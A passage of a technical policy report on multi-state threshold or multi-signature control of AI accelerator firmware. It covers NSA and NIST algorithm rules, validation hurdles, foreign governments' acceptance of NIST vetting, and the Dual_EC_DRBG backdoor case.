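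The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets earlier dates for national security systems through an algorithm list called CNSA 2.0. According to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), firmware signatures for these systems must use ML-DSA-87, LMS or XMSS. NSA excludes SLH-DSA and the multi-tree variants of LMS and XMSS. Stern (2025) wrote in slides from January that NSA expected no major revisions to the list during the transition.

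| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 |
| 31 December 2030 | Owners must have phased out equipment that cannot support it |
| 31 December 2031 | Systems must use its algorithms |
| 2035 | NIST's planned ban; the NSA's goal for making all national security systems quantum-resistant |

The rules for 2027, 2030 and 2031 allow exceptions. The NSA treats firmware as urgent because owners often cannot update the code that checks signatures, so the choice of algorithm lasts for the life of the system. The January 2027 date will almost certainly pass before NIST posts a complete threshold package.

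Hopper and Blackwell's check uses RSA, which is not on the NSA's list, and no threshold scheme can change that, because an interchangeable signature would still be an RSA signature. The first Caliptra specification dates from March 2024, and version 2.0 from July 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). In the earlier version's boot code, a fuse selects either ECDSA alone or ECDSA with LMS, according to a comparison published by the CHIPS Alliance. With LMS switched on, the early chips have an approved algorithm, but they cannot verify ML-DSA. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes the Earl Grey chip as pairing ECDSA on P-256 with SLH-DSA, which is post-quantum but not on the NSA's list.

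These rules bind only US national security systems, and the NSA says it is not dictating algorithms to anyone else. A commercial data centre could keep using GPUs that check their firmware with RSA, and other governments can set their own dates. But a maker that wants to sell one design to everyone has good reason to choose ML-DSA-87 or LMS.

The NSA's list covers the signature but not the method of producing it, which needs separate approval. In the same 2024 document, the agency includes threshold signatures among the technologies with no generally approved solution and tells owners of national security systems to consult the NSA before using them. It considers ML-DSA a reasonable choice where several machines do the signing. LMS and XMSS are less suitable because independent machines could sign with the same one-time key.

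### Whether hash-based signatures can be split

LMS would otherwise suit firmware well, because it depends only on hash functions and the NSA already recommends it. Brandão and Peralta do not expect NIST's hash-based signatures to get an efficient threshold scheme that works for any group size and needs little storage per party. But they think the parties could conceivably start with shares of all the one-time keys and use them up as they sign.

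In Caliptra's LMS format, each public key covers a tree 15 levels deep, with 2^15 = 32,768 one-time keys. Each one-time key consists of 51 chains of 16 values, and each value after the first is the hash of the one before. A signature reveals one 24-byte value from each chain, and the message determines which one. If each party held a share of every value, it would need 51 × 16 × 24 = 19,584 bytes per one-time key, or about 640 megabytes for all 32,768 keys.

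An ordinary computer can easily store that much. A group that signed weekly for 20 years would use only about 1,040 of the one-time keys, so each party would need to store shares of only those keys, about 20 megabytes in total. Storage is therefore less of a concern for firmware than for a service that signs constantly.

Creating the key is still difficult because hashing every chain to its end takes about 25 million hash calculations. The parties must do all of them jointly or rely on a trusted dealer, as Haystack does. Unless someone finds a practical way to create such keys jointly, ML-DSA is the better candidate for a shared firmware key.

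### Which benchmarks matter

The measurements that the call asks for include the computing time per signature and the resources used per signature in a batch of thousands, but these hardly matter to seven states that release firmware at most once a week.

The number of rounds can matter more than computing time. The safest place for a share is a device with no network connection, so a person has to carry each message to it. If that took a day per round, TALUS-MPC's two online rounds would take two days and Mithril's three rounds would take three days per attempt. Quorus would need 16 to 29 days, by Kao and Chang's count, which is too slow for an urgent security patch. With connected devices, Quorus could finish in seconds, so a group should decide how to store its shares before it compares schemes.

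Preparing nonces in advance, which made the second attack on TALUS possible, has little value here because states that rarely sign can create nonces for each release and erase them afterwards.

For the seven states, the most useful measurements use seven signers, four of them corrupt, and the chip's exact parameters. Recovery time after a signer cheats or stops responding also matters, since a fast scheme is of little use if it stalls whenever one state misbehaves. It is acceptable for key generation to take hours, because the group does it only once per key.

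### Several signatures instead of one

A chip could also count separate signatures instead of using threshold cryptography. Each of the seven states would have its own key, and the chip would accept firmware with valid signatures from any five of them. The sizes below come from Caliptra's formats.

| | Signatures, in bytes | Public keys, in bytes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold ML-DSA-87 signature | 4,627 | 2,592 | 7,219 |
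| Five separate ML-DSA-87 signatures, seven keys | 23,135 | 18,144 | 41,279 |
| Five separate LMS signatures, seven keys | 8,100 | 336 | 8,436 |

Separate ML-DSA-87 signatures take nearly six times as much space, but this adds only about 34 kilobytes. Caliptra's firmware file already sets aside 16,588 bytes for its two signers' keys, signatures and related fields. The fuses need no more room for keys, since one 48-byte hash can cover a list of keys of any length. The chip would have to verify five signatures instead of one at boot.

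Five separate LMS signatures and seven keys take only 17% more space than one threshold ML-DSA-87 signature and its key. The states would need no trusted dealer and no joint hashing, because each would create an ordinary LMS key on its own hardware. Each state would have to track which one-time keys it had used, but a mistake would endanger only that state's key.

Signing is also simpler because the states do not exchange protocol messages. They can sign in any order, over several days, with devices from different suppliers. A flaw in one state's device exposes only that state's key. The states do not have to trust the security proof of a new protocol.

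The added complexity is on the chip. Its boot code has to check that five valid signatures come from five different keys, or one state could submit its own signature five times. The code also has to resist an attacker who disturbs the chip's power supply to make the chip skip an instruction. Such a check takes only a few lines, but nobody can change the code, so an error would last as long as the chip. A flaw in a threshold protocol is easier to fix, unless someone has already used it to steal the key.

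#### Who signed

A threshold signature hides who signed, but the states could publish ordinary signatures on each approved file alongside the joint one. This would require no extra checks on the chip, but nothing would force the states to do it. Five states could sign secretly, and the chips would accept the result. If the chip requires the individual signatures, firmware cannot run without a record of who approved it. Some states might prefer secrecy, for example to avoid pressure after refusing an update, but it fits poorly with an agreement that depends on inspection.

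#### Replacing a member

If one of the seven states leaves and another replaces it, a threshold scheme lets the remaining states reshare the key to include the new member without changing the public key in the chips. This is the strongest argument for threshold signing, because the new group can still sign firmware for chips already in use around the world.

But resharing relies on states deleting their old shares, and no inspector can verify a deletion. If five of the original seven states eventually left and secretly kept their first shares, together they could still sign firmware.

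With separate signatures, the chip itself can reject a former member, because burning a revocation bit permanently disables that state's key. Adding a new member is harder. The maker could fuse a list that includes spare keys, each adding 48 bytes to the firmware file, but someone would have to keep the spare private keys safe until new members needed them. Alternatively, the chip could accept a new list signed by five current members. That would require more complicated boot code and a safe place to store the list's version number, to prevent anyone from restoring an old list.

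#### Which chips suit which method

For a new chip, separate signatures look like the better choice for a group as small as seven. They take up a few tens of kilobytes at most, use algorithms that NIST has already standardised, and leave evidence of who approved what. The main requirement is that the maker be willing to add a check to its boot code that counts the signatures.

A threshold scheme is more useful when the chip has a fixed number of signature slots, as Caliptra does today. It lets seven states act as one signer without changing the boot code, if the group's public key is put in the fuses. Neither method can remove the maker's ability to sign alone for accelerators already in data centres, whose only trusted key belongs to the maker.

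## From proposal to approved and validated product

A chip will accept a signature from any interchangeable scheme, whether or not NIST has examined the protocol that produced it. But before a US federal agency could hold a share of the signing key, NIST would have to approve the method, and an accredited laboratory would have to test the product that runs it.

### After the packages arrive

In January Brandão showed the whole process as five steps, "call, submit, post, analyze, report". The report may recommend a follow-up, and Brandão and Peralta reserve the option of calling for more submissions within a narrower scope. Threshold ML-DSA would be an obvious subject for such a call. But on its project page NIST says only that it will "consider devising recommendations and guidelines".

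In March 2025, NIST expected the report in about 2027 (NIST, 2025). That date hasn't changed, but the package deadlines have slipped, so 2028 seems more likely.

### What would make a scheme approved

NIST could approve a threshold scheme in a FIPS or an SP. An SP is more likely, because the signature algorithms already have standards and only the method for using the key jointly still needs to be specified. SP 800-208 is a precedent, since LMS and XMSS are approved even though no FIPS specifies them.

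An SP has little binding force on its own, but it can become binding in practice through FIPS 140-3, the standard for cryptographic products. In *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, a presentation at NIST's threshold workshop, Celi (2023) said that FIPS 140-3 applies to every federal agency that uses cryptography to protect sensitive information. These agencies may use only products that have passed validation. The SP 800-140 series lists the approved algorithms. If NIST added an SP on threshold signing to that list, an agency that wanted to split a signing key would have to follow it.

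The NSA sets the cryptographic requirements for national security systems, and a private chip maker or data centre needs validation only if a contract or regulator requires it.

### How a product is validated

Validation applies to a cryptographic module, which is the hardware, software or firmware that performs the cryptography. The vendor defines the module's boundary and lists the functions the module offers. FIPS 140-3 has four security levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection, while a Level 3 device must detect tampering and erase its secrets. The vendor pays a NIST-accredited laboratory to test the module, and NIST reviews the results with its Canadian partner before issuing a certificate.

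The laboratory also tests each algorithm through a NIST server. *ACVP EdDSA* (Celi, 2026) specifies the exchange. The module's side first sends the server a description of what it supports. The server then sends a set of test cases, receives the answers and returns a verdict on each one. NIST requires separate tests of the simpler functions, such as hashing, that more complex functions depend on. By 2025 NIST had served nearly three million sets of test cases. Only accredited laboratories can use the production server, but anyone can ask for free access to a demonstration version, so a threshold team could try it before submitting a package.

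Algorithm tests can miss serious errors. Celi cited a 2022 flaw in Java, whose ECDSA verification accepted any signature made up of zeros. On a chip with that flaw, an attacker could install any firmware without any state's approval. Celi wanted to turn such published flaws into new tests.

A Level 1 validation takes about 13 to 15 months, according to Lawlor's (2025) slides for the testing laboratory Lightship Security. NIST is automating part of the review, and the testing laboratory atsec reported that a demonstration server for this went live in 2025.

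### Where a threshold signer strains the rules

NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, the report that began the threshold project in 2019, identified several potential difficulties with validation. When NIST invited talks for its January 2026 workshop, it was still asking for ideas on test vectors and reproducibility in distributed systems.

#### The boundary

Suppose each of the seven states keeps its share of the firmware key in its own device. The seven devices could be validated together as a single module, but its boundary would span seven countries, and a change to one state's device would affect the certificate that all of them relied on. Each device could instead have its own certificate, but then no certified module would produce a complete signature, since each device contributes only a part.

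FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, required at its two highest security levels that all but one of the pieces needed to rebuild a split key reveal nothing about the key except its length. Shamir's secret sharing meets this requirement. In 2019 NIST called the requirement insufficient for threshold schemes, because it doesn't stop a device from reassembling the key to use it.

#### The messages

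Algorithm tests compare inputs with outputs, but a threshold signer also sends messages to the other signers, and these can reveal the key even when the final signature is correct. This happened with the broken versions of TALUS, and a test that checked only signatures would have missed the flaw.

A laboratory would therefore have to act as a dishonest signer by sending malformed messages and check how the module reacts. The Threshold Call suggests a similar test, with one party in a known state. NIST warned in 2019 that testers might also be unable to simulate a realistic network between the parties, so tests could miss failures that occur only when messages arrive late or out of order.

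#### The missing test answers

How well a threshold signer fits the existing tests depends on the algorithm. In the ECDSA test, the module creates its own key and signs the server's messages, and the server checks the signatures with the public key. A group of threshold signers could in principle take this test as if it were one signer.

The ML-DSA test is stricter because the server supplies the private key, the message and the random value, which together allow only one correct signature. A laboratory could split the supplied key into shares, but Mithril's signers each draw part of the nonce themselves, so their signature would be valid but differ from the expected one. NIST could verify the signature instead, as it does for ECDSA, but the test would then no longer check how the signer derives its nonce.

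Many threshold schemes also depend on components that NIST has never standardised. For example, Twig needs encryption based on class groups. Other ECDSA schemes use oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of several messages without the sender learning which. In 2019 NIST left open whether such components need their own standards.

#### Repairs

Splitting a key could make repairs easier. If one state's device has a flaw, the other six can keep signing while the vendor fixes it and has it validated again. Because five devices must sign, the group can do without two at a time. If three states had bought the same model, a single flaw would leave only four devices with valid certificates, and the group could not sign under the rules. NIST saw value in validating different implementations for this reason, but each one would need its own tests.

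### Whether validated modules are enough today

A group can't avoid these problems by building its signer from products that already have certificates, as the toy Schnorr signature shows. Party 1 had to compute its nonce plus the challenge times its weight times its share. A standard EdDSA module has no function for this. It derives its own nonce and computes the challenge from that nonce and its own public key, so no series of ordinary signing requests produces party 1's response. The vendor would have to add new code inside the boundary.

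The lists that accompany FIPS 140-3 determine whether that code counts as approved. SP 800-140C lists the approved security functions, including signatures, and SP 800-140D lists the approved ways to generate and establish keys. Their entries refer to published standards and recommendations, and NIST has published none for threshold schemes. A validated module may contain threshold code, but it may not offer threshold signing as an approved service. NIST sometimes lets vendors vouch for a method when no test exists yet, but that option also requires an approved specification.

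A vendor's best counterargument would be that Quorus is just an unusual implementation of ML-DSA. FIPS 204 lets an implementation replace the prescribed steps with mathematically equivalent ones, and Quorus does jointly what a single ML-DSA signer would do. But FIPS 204 also requires the cryptographic module to generate the random values for signing, which assumes that one module does the work. A group in which each device generates part of the randomness fits that wording poorly.

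The answer today is therefore no, unless NIST accepts the equivalence argument. A vendor could find out before spending a year on validation, because the validation programme accepts formal requests for guidance. NIST publishes new guidance regularly. The September 2025 additions in its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* include an item on key encapsulation, which is what ML-KEM does, just over a year after NIST standardised ML-KEM.

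The chip's side is simpler because a validated module must check new firmware with an approved method when loading it, and an interchangeable signature passes that check however the signers produced it. But a certificate covers particular firmware versions, so jointly approved firmware would still need validation for the chip to keep its validated status.

If each state signs separately, it can use an ordinary validated ML-DSA module, and every signature comes from an approved function. The on-chip code that counts the signatures isn't a new cryptographic algorithm.

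### The hardware rule for LMS and XMSS

LMS and XMSS have stricter rules than the other signatures because using a one-time key twice allows forgery. Under SP 800-208, key generation and signing can be validated only in hardware modules with at least Level 3 physical security. The module that signs must also be able to generate keys, and it must never export private key material. Before it releases a signature, it must record in permanent memory that it has used the one-time key. These rules don't apply to a chip that only verifies signatures.

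The export ban exists because a copied key is dangerous even when its operator is honest. If an operator restores a backup from last month, the device will sign again with every one-time key it has used since then.

Haystack conflicts with these rules because its dealer sends private key material out of the module that generated it, and the parties' devices sign with a key they didn't generate. A chip would accept the signatures, but a laboratory could not validate the signer under SP 800-208 as NIST published it in 2020. A distributed key generation protocol would avoid the dealer, but the devices would still have to exchange information derived from secret values, and NIST would have to decide whether that counts as export. NIST may well revisit the rule, given that one of its cryptographers presented Haystack.

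Without backups, losing a device means losing its key. SP 800-208 describes a workaround in which one module's key certifies smaller trees of keys on other modules, but this produces a multi-tree signature, which the NSA's list excludes. Separate LMS signatures are a better solution. Each state creates its key in its own Level 3 device and never exports it. If two of the seven devices fail, the other five can still approve firmware.

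### How long it could take

NIST recently completed two processes that began with a public call and ended with a standard. One was for post-quantum cryptography, and the other produced Ascon. The post-quantum dates below come from NIST's *Workshops and Timeline*.

| Step | Post-quantum cryptography | Lightweight cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Call | December 2016 | August 2018 |
| Submissions due | November 2017 | February 2019 |
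| Selection announced | July 2022 | February 2023 |
| Drafts published | August 2023 | November 2024 |
| Final standards | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| Call to final standard | 7 years 8 months | 7 years |

If NIST published its report in 2028 and then opened a process of the same kind, a threshold standard would arrive in about 2035. Counting the same durations from January 2026 would give 2033, but that is too early because the Threshold Call includes no selection.

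NIST could also skip the selection and draft a recommendation directly from the collected material. It took 25 months to go from selection to final standards in its post-quantum process and 30 months in its lightweight cryptography process. If drafting started at the end of 2027 and took as long, NIST would publish the recommendation in the first half of 2030. The first validated product could follow in 2031, if tests were ready and a laboratory needed 13 to 15 months.

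SP 800-208 took about ten months to go from draft to final version because NIST built it on specifications that the internet standards community had already published. FROST has such a specification too, so NIST could probably issue a recommendation for it before 2030. However, FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which neither the NVIDIA GPUs nor Caliptra checks.

Other cases point to longer delays. NIST chose Falcon for standardisation in July 2022, and its standard was still upcoming in May 2026, according to an interview with NIST's Dustin Moody in Sectigo's *Root Causes 613*. NIST called for additional post-quantum signatures in 2022. According to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, the current round should last about two years, so drafting of a standard would not start until 2028.

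A range of 2030 to 2035 for a threshold ML-DSA recommendation is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Both completed processes set out to produce a standard, whereas NIST has not committed to producing one here. Counting only processes that finished also makes the estimate too optimistic. NIST may well stop at the report.

NIST could rely more on security proofs for a threshold version of ML-DSA than it could for the post-quantum candidates, which could save time. But it would also have to settle the number of parties, the network assumptions and how to handle parties that cheat, and then work out how to test all of it. An ordinary signature standard doesn't require most of this work.

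On the slower timetable, NIST would recommend threshold ECDSA just as its planned 2035 ban on using ECDSA signatures on their own took effect. This gives NIST good reason to start with ML-DSA, although there are more plans for ECDSA and they rest on older research.

### Staff and money

The project page lists four contacts. Brandão works for NIST through a contractor, Strativia. The others are Peralta, Michael Davidson and Moody, who also speaks for NIST's post-quantum project. These four chaired all the sessions of the July preview talks. Brandão chaired all or part of seven of the nine technical sessions at the January workshop, so losing him could set the project back considerably. Other NIST cryptographers contribute reviews, and the submitting teams do most of the technical work.

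The page gives no budget. The clearest evidence about money is the 2025 funding lapse, which pushed the first workshop back by ten weeks.

Threshold cryptography also competes for attention with larger programmes. *NIST Cybersecurity Updates* (Boyens and Chua, 2026) presents AI, post-quantum cryptography and hardware security as priority areas, and includes the security of AI data centres under hardware. Jointly signed AI firmware involves all three, so an agency that wanted a threshold standard sooner could use that overlap to make its case to NIST.

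## Whose cryptographic vetting other governments accept

NIST's approval binds only US federal agencies. A foreign government can accept it, repeat the checks or ignore it, and may choose differently for algorithms, products and protocols. Many governments have adopted NIST's algorithms, but far fewer accept its product certificates. NIST has not yet approved a threshold protocol.

### Governments that follow NIST

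Canada comes closest to full acceptance. Its cyber security agency runs the FIPS 140 validation programme jointly with NIST, so a certificate counts in both countries.

Other allies tend to adopt the algorithms but set their own conditions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends ML-DSA-65 for most uses, while the NSA requires ML-DSA-87. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security recommends using ML-DSA only together with an older type of signature, in case someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA.

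European certification bodies share a list called *Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms*. A group of national agencies known as SOG-IS started it, and the EU's certification framework has since taken it over. The list includes NIST's main algorithms and elliptic curves, as well as German and French curves. It also includes Shamir's secret sharing, so a product may store a key in pieces. But it has no protocol for signing with the pieces, so European evaluators are in much the same position as American laboratories.

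Governments accept foreign security certificates less widely than foreign cryptographic algorithms. More than 30 countries, including the United States, South Korea and India, recognise each other's security evaluations under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, usually only at the lower levels of assurance. China and Russia are not members. The Common Criteria, the evaluation rules behind the arrangement, do not cover the strength of cryptographic algorithms, so each country still decides which algorithms a product may use.

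ETSI, a European standards body, has accepted FIPS 140 Level 3 certificates as one way for certificate authorities to show that their signing devices are secure enough. The testing rules are partly international. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Test requirements for cryptographic modules* describes how laboratories check a module against ISO/IEC 19790, and FIPS 140-3 adopts an earlier edition of that standard. Two countries can still refuse each other's certificates even if they run nearly the same tests.

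Even close allies do their own checks on devices that handle classified information. *Kryptografické prostředky certifikované k datu 26. května 2025* (2025), a list of devices approved for classified use by the Czech cyber security agency NÚKIB, includes eight radios from the American manufacturer L3Harris. The Czech Republic buys the radios from a NATO ally but issues its own certificates for them, with expiry dates.

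### China's separate system

China has its own algorithms, including SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. All three are Chinese national standards and also appear in international standards, according to *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), a presentation by China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards (ICCS).

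The *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019, published in English by China Daily) calls cryptography "commercial" if it protects information that is not a state secret. Products that affect national security or the public interest must pass testing and certification before sale. Operators of critical infrastructure need a government review for purchases that may affect national security, and can be fined up to ten times the purchase price for skipping it.

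Since August 2025, these operators have also had to use tested and certified cryptographic products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Public Security issued Regulations on Management of Use of Commercial* (2025). On 20 November 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee released a draft standard that would turn such duties into technical requirements. ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that critical infrastructure includes any facility whose disruption could severely endanger national security, so a large AI data centre might qualify.

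It is less clear whether Chinese law requires the SM algorithms themselves, a question that China Law & Practice's *The Evolution and Regulation of Commercial Cryptography* (2023) described as unresolved. In practice, a product with only foreign algorithms is at a disadvantage. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists SM algorithms among those that newly added product types must use to be certified. It says that certification is officially voluntary, but that banks demand it and foreign companies find it hard to get. *企业数字化转型过程中涉及境外商用密码产品的合规之道*, a guide by King & Wood Mallesons lawyers Fu, Zhou and Tan (傅, 周 and 谭), warns that foreign products may fail the required assessments because most of their algorithms do not match Chinese standards.

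China already has a procedure that could cover a threshold scheme. The State Cryptography Administration (国家密码管理局) guide *商用密码技术审查鉴定服务指南* invites applications for review of algorithms, protocols and key-management mechanisms for systems that must use commercial cryptography. A threshold signing protocol plausibly fits two of those categories. The applicant supplies a technical description, a self-assessment and code. The technology must be secure, suitable for its use and more innovative than existing methods, and must pass tests and an expert review. Chinese officials could therefore approve a threshold protocol before NIST does, but other governments would have no more reason to accept that approval than China has to accept NIST's.

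China is also choosing its own post-quantum algorithms. ICCS launched the programme in February 2025 and took proposals for public-key and hash algorithms from October 2025 to June 2026. Like NIST, it welcomes international cooperation and public review. It plans to announce winners but reserves the right to modify them. Experts cited in The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* attribute the programme to worries about American back doors and a wish for technological self-reliance.

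ML-DSA uses lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes keys smaller and signing faster. Wang Xiaoyun, a prominent cryptographer at Tsinghua University, argues that this structure somewhat weakens security, and many Chinese researchers prefer lattices without it. China may well adopt a post-quantum signature that a chip built for ML-DSA cannot verify.

### Russia, South Korea and the algebra of national signatures

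Russia's national standards, which carry the prefix GOST, include GOST R 34.10-2012 for digital signatures. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's domestic intelligence agency, certifies cryptographic products for government use. Some of Russia's neighbours inherited older GOST algorithms and are now replacing them. The Central Certification Authority's *Clarification of legislation in the field of ETS* explains that Ukraine is moving its electronic signature system from a GOST hash function to Kupina, a Ukrainian design. The authority put its new keys into operation in February 2026.

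South Korea, a US ally, has its own validation scheme, the Korea Cryptographic Module Validation Program. Public bodies need modules validated under it to protect sensitive unclassified information, and a FIPS 140 certificate does not meet this requirement. The scheme accepts RSA and ECDSA signatures alongside the Korean designs KCDSA and EC-KCDSA. For many years its approved ciphers were Korean and did not include AES. South Korea's post-quantum competition chose the signature schemes HAETAE and AIMer.

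A state that insisted on its own signature algorithm could still split the key, but this is easier with some national algorithms than with others. In the table, d is the private key, k is the secret nonce, and r and e are numbers that all the signers can know.

| Country | Signature | Response the signer computes | Ease of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ECDSA | (e + r·d) / k | Hard |
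| China | SM2 | (k − r·d) / (1 + d) | Hard |
| South Korea | EC-KCDSA | d·(k − e) | Hard |
| Russia | GOST R 34.10-2012 | r·d + k·e | Easy |

The GOST signer multiplies each secret by a public number and adds the results, so the parties' partial responses can be added together, as in the Schnorr example. The other three multiply or divide one secret by another, which requires the additional techniques used in threshold ECDSA. A threshold version of GOST would still need its own defence against attackers who take part in many signings at once.

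NIST does not specify SM2, GOST or EC-KCDSA, so a threshold version of any of them would belong in Class S. None of the three appears in the one-line descriptions that NIST (2026) gives for the 60 previews. All four signatures in the table are also vulnerable to quantum attacks.

### The generator with a hidden key

Foreign governments have reason to be cautious about NIST's approval. In June 2006 NIST published SP 800-90, which recommended four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, probably contained a back door.

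A generator of this kind keeps a secret number, its state, and uses it to produce both an output and the next state. Dual_EC_DRBG does this with two fixed points on an elliptic curve, called P and Q. The small group from the first section shows what can go wrong. Suppose Q is 2 and P is 8, with arithmetic modulo 23. If the state is 4, the output is 2^4 = 16, and the next state is 2, the remainder of 8^4 = 4,096. The next output is then 2^2 = 4.

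Someone who sees only the output 16 should not be able to find the next state. But P is 2^3, so anyone who knows the number 3 can find it by cubing the output. 16^3 is also 4,096, so the result is again 2, the generator's next state. That person can then predict every later number the generator produces.

At full size, nobody can calculate the hidden number from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have picked the number first and used it to derive one point from the other. NIST published the points without explaining where they came from.

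Predictable random numbers can reveal signing keys. In the single-signer example in the first section, the nonce was 2, the challenge 5 and the response 4. Anyone who had predicted the nonce could subtract it from the response and divide by the challenge to get the private key, which is 2/5 modulo 11, or 7.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the problem in a short talk at a cryptography conference. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, but an attacker who has the hidden number can recover them by trying only about 65,000 possibilities. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse NIST of planting the weakness, and NIST left the generator in place for six more years.

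In September 2013 the *New York Times*, reporting on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness and pushed the standard on an international group. NIST advised against using the generator within days, dropped it from a draft in April 2014 and published the final revision without it in June 2015. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA holds the hidden number, so the evidence consists of the leaked documents, the unexplained points and the ease of planting such a number.

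Another attacker later exploited the design. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. The software used Dual_EC_DRBG with a Q that Juniper had chosen, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced it with a different one. Anyone who knew the matching hidden number could then decrypt private connections through those firewalls.

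### What the case says about one government's approval

Products containing Dual_EC_DRBG could pass validation because a laboratory checks whether a generator gives the expected outputs, and a generator with a back door in its specification does. Testing can show that a product follows a specification, but not that whoever wrote the specification was honest. International standardisation did not help either, since ISO/IEC 18031 had included the generator in 2005.

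Public review worked in that outsiders found the problem 14 months after NIST published its recommendation, but NIST failed to act on their warning. A government considering a NIST-approved threshold protocol would therefore want to know whether independent cryptographers had studied it and how NIST had responded to their objections.

The damage to trust extended beyond this generator. In 2018 national delegations at ISO/IEC rejected a proposal to add the NSA's lightweight ciphers Simon and Speck to an international standard, after critics from allied countries complained that the NSA had not explained its design choices well enough. Russia has met similar suspicion. In 2019 the French researcher Léo Perrin showed that a component shared by two GOST algorithms had a hidden mathematical structure, although its designers had suggested that they picked it largely at random. Nobody has published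 an attack that uses the structure.

### NIST's reply

An outside panel advised NIST in 2014 to build up its own cryptographic expertise so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary. In March 2016 NIST published IR 7977, which describes how it develops cryptographic standards and sets out principles that include transparency, openness and global acceptability. The report also covers NIST's work with the NSA, which US law still requires NIST to consult.

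The best evidence of NIST's openness is that foreign cryptographers designed some of its algorithms. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed AES, and a mostly European team designed ML-DSA. Both algorithms won public selection processes in which cryptographers from around the world tried to break the candidates. A state that distrusts the NSA can therefore trust AES without having to trust NIST.

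The Threshold Call follows the same approach, and Brandão encouraged every team to open its own discussion thread to invite criticism. Public plans and code should make it harder to hide something than it was in 2006, but reviewers would still need to examine fixed numbers in the specifications.

Some key generation protocols depend on such numbers. A party may commit to a value m by publishing 2^m × h^t, where t is random and h is a fixed number. If h is 8, then m = 1 with t = 2 and m = 4 with t = 1 both give 2^7. Someone who knows that 8 is 2^3 can therefore claim to have committed to either value, and could use this to hand out inconsistent shares. The usual defence is to derive h by hashing a public phrase, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and nobody can choose a convenient h.

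Although NIST's process is open, NIST decides which comments to accept and which algorithms to approve. Foreign governments can read the whole discussion, but they have no vote.

### Specifications from other bodies

The Crypto Forum Research Group produced RFC 9591, the FROST specification published in June 2024. The group is part of the Internet Research Task Force, a sister organisation of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Anyone may join the group's discussions, and no government controls the result. But RFC 9591 is informational and not an IETF standard. RFCs also describe China's SM and Russia's GOST algorithms, so publication as an RFC does not imply that the internet community recommends an algorithm.

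The specification is precise enough to implement. It gives test values and covers five combinations of group and hash function, including Ed25519 for EdDSA. Another combination uses NIST's P-256 curve but produces Schnorr signatures, which a chip that checks for ECDSA signatures would reject. Anyone who wanted ECDSA or ML-DSA would need a different specification.

ISO/IEC gives governments a more formal role, because national standards bodies vote on its documents. The United States, China, Russia and South Korea all take part in its work on cryptography. Its standard for signatures, ISO/IEC 14888-3, includes ECDSA, SM2, the Russian signature algorithm and EC-KCDSA, so each country can cite the same international standard while using its own algorithm.

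For threshold cryptography, ISO/IEC has so far standardised components:

| Standard | Content |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19592-1 (2016) | Secret sharing: general terms and properties |
| ISO/IEC 19592-2 (2017) | Secret sharing: specific methods, including Shamir's |
| ISO/IEC 4922-1 (2023) | Multi-party computation: general terms and properties |
| ISO/IEC 4922-2 (2024) | Multi-party computation on shared secrets, including addition and multiplication |

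Another part of the 4922 series, on a technique called garbled circuits, was still in preparation when the 2024 part appeared. Quorus and some threshold ECDSA schemes use the kind of arithmetic that ISO/IEC 4922-2 covers. But neither series specifies a complete protocol for signing with ECDSA or ML-DSA, and a protocol built from standard components still needs its own security proof.

### Who takes part in the NIST call

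The January 2026 workshop drew more than 600 registrations from over 50 countries, according to NIST. There were about 250 logins on the first day and 100 on the last. Of the 44 speakers, 21 had affiliations outside the United States, in eleven countries, most of them European. One speaker had an affiliation in China, one in South Korea, and none in Russia. In July, nine of the ten teams had a speaker based outside the United States, according to NIST's programme.

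Chinese researchers have contributed to at least two plans. Xiaojie Guo of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute spoke in January for the team behind MiniMPC, which covers ciphers and hashing. Twig, the plan from Shandong University, produces ECDSA signatures, so it would not help a Chinese operator that needed SM2.

These figures are good evidence that foreign experts consider the process worth their time, and a wide range of reviewers makes a flaw harder to hide. They are weak evidence that foreign governments accept the vetting, because registrants for a free online event state their own country, and a university researcher who submits a scheme does not commit a ministry to using it.

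Yuchen Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* credits Jintai Ding of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University with co-inventing ML-KEM, the encryption algorithm that NIST standardised. A team mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed another candidate, LAC, which reached the second round of NIST's post-quantum project. China nevertheless launched its own programme six months after NIST published the finished standards.

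## Whether states need an approved threshold standard first

Rival governments may want joint control over the same chips even if they approve different cryptographic algorithms. In 2025, researchers published detailed proposals for such control. The most detailed relies on ordinary signatures, so joint control may not have to wait for a threshold standard.

### What the proposals ask of the signing scheme

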